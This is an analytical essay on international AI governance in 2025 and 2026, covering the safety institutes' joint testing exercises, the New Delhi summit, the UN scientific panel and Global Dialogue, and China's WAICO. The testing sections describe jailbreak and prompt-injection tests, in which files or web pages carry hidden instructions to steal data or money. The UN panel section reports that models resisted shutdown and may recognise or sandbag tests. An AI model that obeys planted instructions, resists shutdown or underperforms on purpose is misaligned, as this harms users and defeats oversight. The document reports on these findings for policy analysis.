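The first exercise was a trial of the process, and the institutes knew that two of its three benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that all three lead institutes gave Llama eight worked examples of arithmetic problems and had it reason step by step. Llama still scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, against 96.4% in the United States' test. When the institutes compared code and transcripts, they traced the gap to how they extracted answers from the model's text and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

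The reading comprehension scores differed because the two teams deliberately tested the model in different ways. The American team had it reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, and it scored 82.7 on a scale that combines precision and completeness. The British team gave it basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. Neither result is wrong, but the American figure is a better estimate of what the model can do when someone works hard to get the most out of it, which is usually what matters for dangerous capabilities. If governments agreed on a threshold of 80 for some capability, the same model could exceed it in the American test but not in the British one.

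The second exercise tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. The institutes translated about 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (trying to get around a model's safeguards). Singapore ran two models in ten languages and had a third model grade the answers. Speakers of each language then checked the answers and the grades.

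*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English. The share of acceptable answers stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results, and protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In several languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. Most results come from a single run, and few people checked each language, so small differences between languages mean little.

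In the cybersecurity part of that exercise, Britain ran Mistral Large on a public benchmark and on one France developed internally. The institutes had learned from the first exercise and agreed on their instructions to the model before they began. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made the review faster and more robust.

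The July 2025 exercise was the largest and had the most worrying results. In one part, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each language, along with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but required the agent to read a file or web page with hidden instructions to steal data or money. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. The best rates in the earlier tests of conversation had reached about 99%.

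These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because on some harmless tasks an agent also failed if it couldn't use the tools. Failures to carry out harmless tasks were common, at around 30% in English. Seah and colleagues also warn that the two exercises used different models and subjects. But the results suggest that safeguards that work in conversation may work less well when a model can act.

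The automated graders did badly too. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. They were usually too lenient, and disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some agents also appeared to recognise that they were in a simulation, which makes a test less informative if it changes how they behave. One produced a fake identity and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

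UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, in the cybersecurity tests, agents ran into software faults on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) lists the EU's AI Office, Britain and Australia as the three members that ran these evaluations.

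Members shared the work very unevenly. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded the role of every member in the published reports. Singapore and Britain ran models in all three exercises, while Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them, and the scoring followed Singapore's framework. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles. They also found no further joint exercise published by October 2026, 15 months after the third.

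### What the tests say about cooperation

The network published the results of the second exercise on 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. American staff had contributed to this joint product of ten governments just as their own government was declining to sign the summit statement. Technical cooperation can evidently survive a political dispute, at least among allies. It was still affected, since the United States went from joint leader in the first exercise to adviser in the second. It took no part in the third, possibly because the Commerce Department had reorganised its institute a month earlier. By December the Americans were hosting the network again.

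The tests cannot show whether the most capable models are safe. When it published the second exercise, the network warned readers not to treat it as a sign that any system was fit for release. None of the three exercises tested whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or whether it might escape its operators' control. Individual institutes do some of this sensitive work on their own, but the published exercises provide no evidence that the members share it.

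The exercises also provide no evidence about cooperation between rivals, because China has never taken part. Secrecy is a good reason to keep China away from unreleased American models, but a weaker reason to exclude it from exercises like the first two, which used models that anyone could download and mostly public benchmarks. Chinese testers would have learned few secrets from comparing scores on school arithmetic problems, and the other institutes might have learned how Chinese testers work.

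### The declaration that both powers endorsed

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth summit in the series and the first in a developing country. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) says some 300,000 people could attend and describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

The declaration came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day later than most people expected, and both the United States and China supported it (Fortune, 2026). By then, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala soon raised the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

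The AI Impact Summit (2026) list of endorsers also includes Russia, Iran, Israel, Ukraine and every member of the G7. Five of the six original Bletchley countries missing from the Paris list endorsed the New Delhi text, the exception being Türkiye. Twelve African countries endorsed it, up from seven in Paris. New Delhi was the most successful of the four summits by participation.

The endorsers agreed to very little, and the declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It has seven themes, including access to computing resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. Under most of them, the endorsers "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary product, such as a charter on spreading access to AI or a handbook on training workers.

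The New Delhi text does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm". In its one passage on trust, the endorsers recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of testing tools and good practices. The Paris signatories had at least commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and named eight other international bodies. The New Delhi text does not mention any earlier summit, any UN process or the network of testing institutes, although it takes note of a new network of institutions that use AI for science.

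Companies made two promises of their own, which the Indian government called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They will publish anonymised data on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and productivity, and they will strengthen evaluations in different languages and contexts. The participants include Indian firms such as Sarvam and Soket as well as global frontier developers, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. TIME noted that the commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on AI risks. In Seoul, companies had promised to halt development if they could not keep severe risks below a threshold. The promise on evaluations does continue useful work by the network, whose tests had found weaker safeguards outside English.

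### What the United States accepted and what it rejected

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios explained why the United States rejects global governance of AI. He welcomed the summits' move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but doubted that it was much more than cosmetic. He complained that too many forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue, keep up "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that AI governance must be local and that countries should not join international efforts that are "purely symbolic" or that sacrifice their self-determination.

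The declaration seems largely symbolic, yet the United States endorsed it, unlike the Paris statement. Nawar argues in *Global AI governance at a crossroads* that the Paris statement could have led to supranational constraints, while the New Delhi text stayed within voluntary coordination. This explanation is only partly convincing, since the Paris statement was not binding either. The contents probably mattered more. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their support for the UN's panel and dialogue and wanted to avoid market concentration, and the New Delhi text contains neither point. Brookings suggests the endorsement may signal openness to voluntary cooperation, and American participation in the testing network supports that reading.

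Kratsios also argued that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and isolates developing countries. The concern about isolation is reasonable, because costly rules could keep small countries and firms out of the market. But if safeguards are weaker and automated graders less reliable in languages such as Kiswahili, as the joint tests suggest, people in developing countries have more reason than Americans to want better testing.

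China endorsed the declaration but, according to TIME, was "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year. Both powers' support for the declaration is therefore poor evidence of contact between them.

Frontier risk was still on the programme, but only as a minor topic. Yoshua Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report, which discusses both thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commitments to act if a model reaches them. Brookings found that the summit still addressed safety, as a practical matter of testing and standards. Such discussion keeps knowledge circulating, but governments made no decisions on these issues.

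The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office, lists two priorities for it, seizing the opportunities of AI and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" is back, but it describes the use of AI, which may leave out dangers that arise while companies develop their models. The Swiss government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has ruled out letting sponsors influence the agenda. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

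### A division of work, or a network without direction?

One could see these developments as a sensible division of work. The summits have become a broad forum on access and development, which nearly any government can support, while a small group of capable institutes works on testing away from political disputes. Brookings argued more generally in 2025 that like-minded countries can achieve the deepest cooperation and that wider forums have less common ground. The network's record fits this view quite well. It kept all ten members through a change of American policy, it corrected its methods from one exercise to the next, and its guidance may help evaluators more than another declaration would have.

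The less favourable reading is that the network lost its purpose when the summits dropped frontier risk. Ministers at Seoul had wanted shared thresholds for severe risk, and applying them would have required comparable tests. Without thresholds, the purpose of comparable tests is unclear. In February 2026, the network listed as an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how the thing measured could lead to real harm. France's institute has since advised evaluators with limited resources to establish first which decision their work will inform and which results would change it. No international body has specified a decision for the network's tests to inform.

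Two weeks before the New Delhi summit, Kenya, South Korea and Britain, all members of the network, co-hosted a meeting on AI diplomacy in New York. Participants named the lack of shared definitions of harm, safety thresholds and evaluation methods as a major gap, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). The network is working on evaluation methods, but technical staff have no mandate to set safety thresholds, because deciding how much risk is acceptable is a political choice.

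The second reading is more accurate on frontier risk, but it overstates the summits' responsibility. The institutes' first joint test, which came before the Paris summit, already dealt only with method. The institutes also take direction from their own governments, which can use the results at home. But there is no longer any plan to turn those results into a common decision. A division of work requires someone to do the political part, and no summit since Seoul has tried to do it.

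Institutional integration is strong within the network, whose members share tools, data and guidance, but the network's links to the summits have weakened. It grew out of the Seoul summit, and its members planned to meet in New Delhi, but the governments there did not mention it or give it a task. The New Delhi summit text was also less connected to other forums than the Paris text.

There is little open conflict between norms, partly because the New Delhi endorsers adopted so few. American hostility to "risk-focused obsessions" is hard to reconcile with what the United States signed at Bletchley, and it could become a broad contradiction if another forum tried to revive the work on thresholds. But American staff in the network still help others measure risks.

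The actor constellation has improved since Paris for the summits and is unchanged for testing. The United States and China both support the New Delhi summit text, but only the United States belongs to the network of testing institutes. The fragmentation is still cooperative, but the wide agreement does not extend to frontier risk. The Bletchley Declaration remains the only text from the four summits in which both countries acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

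## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, 2025 and 2026

The summits have stopped attempting political decisions on frontier risk. The United Nations is an obvious place to make them because almost every government already belongs to it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue where governments could discuss it. Both began their main work in 2026, and the United States objected to both.

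### What resolution 79/325 created

Governments promised the panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 but left their design open. They settled it 11 months later in UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so no government, including the US government, insisted on voting against it.

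The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are not eligible. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

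Each year the panel writes one report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and it can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It reviews existing research and doesn't test models itself. Its reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and the panel isn't allowed to cover military AI.

Governments meet with companies, researchers and civil society groups in the Dialogue for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. The resolution lists seven subjects for discussion, including safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity, human rights and open-source software. The panel presents its annual report at the Dialogue, which is the main way its findings reach governments. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, then write a summary. The Dialogue has no power to regulate or enforce anything.

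The first panel members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The resolution sets no end date for either body, but the Assembly may decide whether to continue their terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Governments could therefore change or end the panel's work while its first members still have more than a year to serve.

Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* why the resolution contains so few procedural details. The developing countries wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating its experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Unable to agree on detailed principles, governments adopted a vague text and left the panel to write its own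 rules.

Governments help set the questions for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, and each assessment cycle takes six to seven years. Without these steps, the AI panel can work much faster, but no government has endorsed its conclusions, so any government can ignore them with little consequence.

### The vote in February 2026

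More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany.

When the list reached the General Assembly, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

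The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called both the panel and the Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. Euronews (2026) also quotes her saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate".

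This description of the two bodies is inaccurate, since neither can dictate or regulate anything. The American argument is more plausible as a worry about what they might become. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, recalled the group's call for "comprehensive international frameworks" on AI, which is the sort of ambition the United States wants to stop early.

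The United States expressed its opposition more openly in the vote than in August, when it let the resolution pass. Between those two events, Kratsios spoke in the Security Council and rejected centralised control of AI. But within two weeks of the vote, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so it seems to object more to the UN's role than to international texts on AI in general.

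Ukraine abstained for a different reason. It supported the panel but had serious reservations about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, because it saw a potential conflict of interest in his links with Russian state institutions. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes him as a managing director at Sberbank, a large Russian bank.

The panel's supporters also wanted different things from it. China urged the panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". Britain emphasised independence and scientific rigour, and asked the members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. These priorities are compatible, but they compete for the attention of 40 part-time experts and for space in one annual report.

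### What the panel reported in July

The panel met for the first time on 3 March and elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. It released its first report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. Ressa told reporters that the members had written it in about a month and a half.

The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that AI capabilities are improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The UN panel also cites research in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete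 doubled every four to seven months.

These figures were soon out of date. The panel's data ran only to May. In November METR, the evaluator whose measure of task length the panel had used, reported that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. An annual report will always have this problem, though the panel can update parts of the report through its thematic briefs.

More worryingly, the panel concludes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. In laboratory tests, models have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can also recognise when they are being tested, and could deliberately perform worse on a test for dangerous capabilities. The state institutes had already seen signs of this problem in their joint tests.

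Researchers are working on ways to look inside a model for signs of deception. The panel considers these methods promising but notes that trusted outside evaluators would need deeper access from companies to use some of them on closed models. Companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mostly see the test data that companies choose to share.

The panel also discusses the risk thresholds that companies promised at Seoul. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their internal thresholds, but they still define these thresholds themselves, without standard evaluations or outside verification. The panel describes the lack of shared thresholds as a basic weakness, two years after ministers at Seoul planned to work on them.

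The panel warns that the gap between AI capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", for instance if AI allows novices to carry out attacks with cyber or biological tools. It does not estimate how likely this is. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but the panel considers the extent of this danger poorly understood. It does not cover the military aspects of chemical and biological risks.

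A United Nations (2026) press release quotes Bengio as warning that science cannot currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". This claim about missing evidence of safety is easier to defend than a prediction of disaster. It may be enough for policy, since in many other industries companies must show that a dangerous product is safe before they sell it.

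The report is especially relevant to fragmentation because members from the United States, China and Russia affirmed broad agreement with its findings, although none had to endorse every point. The members don't speak for their governments, so their agreement is a weaker political commitment than the Bletchley Declaration. But the report is much more specific about loss of control than anything both the United States and China have signed. Ressa described it as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and said the need for agreement had pushed the text towards the centre.

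### Why the panel made no recommendations

The panel could not prescribe policy under the resolution, but reporters at the launch asked several times why it had not done so. One from Al Jazeera asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. The question came just after the US government let Anthropic restore two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which an export-control order had forced the company to disable worldwide for 18 days. The US had made this decision alone, though it affected users everywhere.

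Bengio answered, in a briefing transcribed by the United Nations, that recommendations would make the panel's work very politicised and damage its ability to supply evidence. He said scientists should establish what is true and leave governments and the public to decide what they want. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's executive summaries as an example of what happens when these roles are mixed. Ressa added that avoiding prescriptions made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

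An AFP reporter raised the best objection, arguing that climate scientists also began by describing the problem and that it didn't work. Bengio replied that the Dialogue has the political mandate the panel lacks, and that scientists can still argue for policies in their own names, as he and Ressa both do. This division of labour is reasonable, but it works only if the Dialogue uses that mandate.

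The panel did not stay entirely within its role either. It writes in its report that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and that a UN-based platform is "one promising option" for regular talks among developers, governments and scientists. These statements come close to recommendations, and the last one favours the organisation that created the panel. The panel presents a UN platform as complementary to the summits and other venues, but a government that already suspects the UN of overreach could still cite such passages.

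### Doubts about the panel's independence

Oweke reports that governments widely agreed on protecting the panel from large technology companies. Yet four of its 40 members hold their main jobs at such companies in the United States, including Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta. During the negotiations, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) advised that the expert committee should have no direct ties to industry or government. That rule would have excluded people with first-hand knowledge of frontier models, since companies develop most of these models. Four members cannot control the panel's text, but its readers need to know what interests those members have.

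A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, set out a fuller criticism. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating a panel, so this was not hostility to the idea. They made four main complaints:

- The report names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it contains no declarations of members' interests.
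- It presents a smooth consensus, although the panel's task includes documenting disagreements.
- It warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own models but uses much evidence from developers or groups close to them.
- It emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk without explaining how the panel chose its priorities.

Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to publish its methods, its members' interests and the competing views on contested questions. They also suggested pooled funding, so that no donor's money is tied to a particular product. They did not claim that anyone had captured the panel.

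The complaint about money is persuasive. In the resolution, the Assembly encourages voluntary contributions that "are made public in the interest of full transparency", and a list of donors without amounts arguably does not meet that standard. The complaint about consensus also has merit. The report discusses disputed forecasts of economic growth in some detail, but readers cannot tell which members disagreed about loss of control, or why.

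The other two are weaker. Some evidence comes from developers, including most of the panel's account of Anthropic's Mythos model and its ability to find software flaws, but the main figures on capabilities come from Epoch AI and METR, which do not develop frontier models. The report covers seven areas, including health, jobs, human rights, children and languages. Frontier risk is prominent in the summary but is the main subject of only a small part of the report.

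Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* makes the more basic objection that questions such as how states should build computing capacity or attract investment are political, however neutrally the panel treats the evidence. Nearly all scientific advice to governments addresses political questions, which is a reason to explain the choice of questions openly.

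The UN had already answered part of the criticism in its *FAQ*, which predates the report. The *FAQ* states that members must disclose their interests and that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The secretariat supports the scientific work but does not direct it. These rules help protect the panel from interference by UN officials, but they do not meet the demand for publication, because outsiders cannot judge a member's independence from a disclosure that only the UN can see.

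The secretariat remains disputed. According to Oweke, governments were unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run it and wanted to draw on the wider UN system. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with help from agencies such as the ITU and UNESCO. Tucker and colleagues object that the office has its own policy mandate.

### The panel and the International AI Safety Report

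Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned. For the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) worked with more than 100 experts to review the evidence on general-purpose AI. Two international assessments led by the same person could easily look like duplication.

| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
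|---|---|---|
| Mandate | From governments at the Bletchley summit | From the General Assembly, in resolution 79/325 |
| Authors | More than 100 experts under Bengio; 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated an advisory panel | 40 members appointed by the Assembly, with Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs |
| Scope | Capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
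| Timing | February 2026, before the New Delhi summit | July 2026, before the Geneva Dialogue |
| Capabilities | Still improving rapidly, especially in mathematics and coding | Still improving rapidly, and possibly accelerating |
| Main problem for governments | Evidence may arrive too late to act on | The same "evidence dilemma", with the Safety Report cited as a source |

The panel and the Safety Report overlap most on frontier risk. The panel cites the Safety Report for several important points, including the evidence dilemma and how much safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill. This probably helped the panel finish so quickly. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because the panel drew on the Safety Report and the two share a leader.

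The panel and the Safety Report do not contradict each other, and they differ enough in scope and audience to justify both. The Safety Report is a specialised review of general-purpose AI. The panel covers much more, such as the effect of AI on farming, elections and children's rights, and every UN member state has a formal role in choosing the panel's members. The United Nations contrasts the panel with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives", but this poorly describes the Safety Report, which is already in its second edition. It would be more accurate to present the panel as a way to bring the Safety Report's evidence, along with much else, to governments that did not attend the Bletchley summit.

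The relationship is therefore mostly supportive, with some duplication that could become wasteful once the panel produces full reports every year. It is also informal, since the resolution does not mention the Safety Report and the link depends on citations and on Bengio's role in both. If he left either post, the work of the panel and the report could become less connected.

### What happened in Geneva

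The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports the co-chairs' official count of more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. More than 1,000 organisations from outside government also took part. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives higher figures of about 4,000 people from more than 170 countries. By either count, more countries took part than endorsed any of the summit declarations.

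Guterres had set high expectations for the Dialogue. At the launch of the panel's report, he said it would "begin to turn science into shared action" and told governments not to wait.

The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. They observed four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

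1. AI has great promise for development, provided governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Protecting human rights, and especially protecting children, matters at every stage of an AI system's life.
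4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring existing initiatives closer together.

None of the four mentions loss of control, catastrophic harm or the most capable models. The panel had reported on all of these less than a week before the Dialogue opened, and the resolution lists safe, secure and trustworthy AI as the first subject for discussion. At the New Delhi summit in February, governments had also received a detailed scientific warning, in the Safety Report, and then recorded agreement on other subjects.

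This outcome follows partly from the Dialogue's purpose. The Assembly asked it to discuss how AI can contribute to the UN's development goals and help close digital divides, and most countries have far more direct experience of poor infrastructure than of frontier models. A two-day first meeting was also unlikely to produce agreement on thresholds. But the outcome shows that linking a scientific panel to a political forum does not ensure that governments take up the panel's most difficult findings.

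The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) connects these differences to the Dialogue's inclusiveness, which gives it legitimacy but also makes substantive agreement harder. The climate talks faced the same difficulty, but it is greater in the UN's AI talks because the United States disputes that the UN should be holding them. The Dialogue converged mostly on development and children, which does not fit Kratsios's complaint in New Delhi that such forums spread fear.

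### Preparing for New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as its co-chairs (NYU Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). South Korea hosted the 2024 summit and belongs to the testing network, so it is more familiar than most countries with the unfinished work on frontier risk.

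These co-chairs have a harder task than the first pair. The resolution requires them to hold consultations among governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Governments must accept the same wording to reach a common understanding, whereas a summary can record their disagreements. The co-chairs must also decide how to run the consultations and which themes to include. The result will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

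An understanding on child protection would be the easiest to reach. The subject stood out among the themes of the first summary, and the G7 leaders made their clearest AI commitments on it in June. Capacity-building also has wide support. An understanding on frontier risk would be harder to reach, but a modest one could still be useful. For example, governments could accept the panel's finding that companies' risk thresholds lack outside verification and ask for options for providing it, without having to give the UN any authority over models.

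By then they should have better evidence, because the panel has started to publish thematic briefs and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, expects the next annual report to inform the New York session. The Geneva AI Summit, seven weeks after that session, could take up whatever the UN leaves unfinished, or it could repeat the UN's discussions.

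### Is the UN now the core institution?

The UN has the near-universal membership that a core institution needs, and the attendance in Geneva shows that most members wanted to use the forum. The many countries that had not taken part in any forum on frontier risk now have a regular place in discussions of AI governance and access to the panel's evidence.

The UN does not have the detailed principles that a core institution also needs. The panel may not prescribe policy, the Dialogue cannot make rules, and a developer or testing institute could not work out what to do from the four areas of convergence. The more detailed instructions on frontier risk are still in the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima code and the EU code. The UN has no formal influence over those texts, though it can inform the bodies behind them. The panel's report lists the summits and the testing network among the other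 venues for dialogue, but none of these bodies or venues has to follow the UN's work.

The UN also does not have the support of all the major actors. China voted for the panel and has repeatedly favoured a central role for the UN. The United States voted against the panel and called both the panel and the Global Dialogue an overreach. According to the panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. A core institution rejected by the American government would lack the country with the most influence over frontier models.

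The American position is also evidence of norm conflict, and in one respect stronger evidence than the refusal to sign in Paris, because the United States put forward a contrary principle, that the UN should not dictate AI governance. The Group of 77 wants comprehensive international frameworks. If these are to come from the UN, success for one side makes the other's aim harder to achieve, which is a broad contradiction. But the conflict is about who should govern AI, not what developers should do about dangerous models, and it has few practical effects as long as the UN bodies only study and discuss.

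No rival bloc formed around the vote. American allies supported the panel, American scientists sit on it, and the United States remains a UN member with a seat in the Dialogue. The situation looks more like the US staying outside the Kyoto Protocol than like two camps with separate institutions, though AI still has no equivalent of the UN climate convention. The panel and the Dialogue rely on existing UN resources and voluntary donations.

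The comparison with climate also suggests that a core institution can take time to develop. Governments created the IPCC in 1988 but did not adopt the climate convention until 1992. The UN now has a scientific panel and a universal forum on AI, and governments will have a chance to add principles at the review in September 2027. The United States has no veto in the General Assembly and, judging by the February figures, could not stop it from renewing both mandates. It could still refuse to take part in whatever the two bodies produce, which would leave the UN with the support of nearly every country except the one where most frontier models are built.

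## Chinese-led and US-led organisations and the talks between the two governments, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 China and the United States each began to build an international AI organisation outside the UN. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body based in Shanghai. The United States assembled Pax Silica, a group of governments that cooperate on the supply chains AI depends on. In 2026 the two governments also resumed direct talks about AI, outside any multilateral forum.

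WAICO and Pax Silica are the first pair of organisations since 2023 that could plausibly make the fragmentation conflictive.

### A treaty signed in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. Cao's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reports that the government presented the proposal as part of its efforts to make AI development open, inclusive and equitable. Xi Jinping promoted it in November at a meeting of APEC, a group of 21 Pacific economies that includes China and the United States. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' part of that meeting, while Xi used it to present China as a champion of multilateral cooperation on AI. By June 2026 China was stepping up preparations for WAICO, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence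 Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Twelve of the signatories were Asian countries and ten were African, and the others included Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia, Belarus and Russia, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more governments signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

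The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation whose purpose is to promote international cooperation on AI and global AI governance. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software.

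Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describe three areas of work for WAICO. The first and most important is helping developing countries build AI capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation. The second is matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it. The third is supporting the UN, including the Global Digital Compact. Sun and Zhou say the agreement covers WAICO's structure and decision-making procedures, but do not describe either. The voting rules will determine whether WAICO can adopt standards that some members oppose.

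The language on safety is general. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), WAICO should ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC also lists promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI among its objectives. But none of the three areas of work includes testing frontier models, setting thresholds for severe risk or sharing information about incidents.

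Xi opened the 2026 conference the day after the signing. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that he promised to improve China's laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. His most concrete offer to other countries was 5,000 training places over five years.

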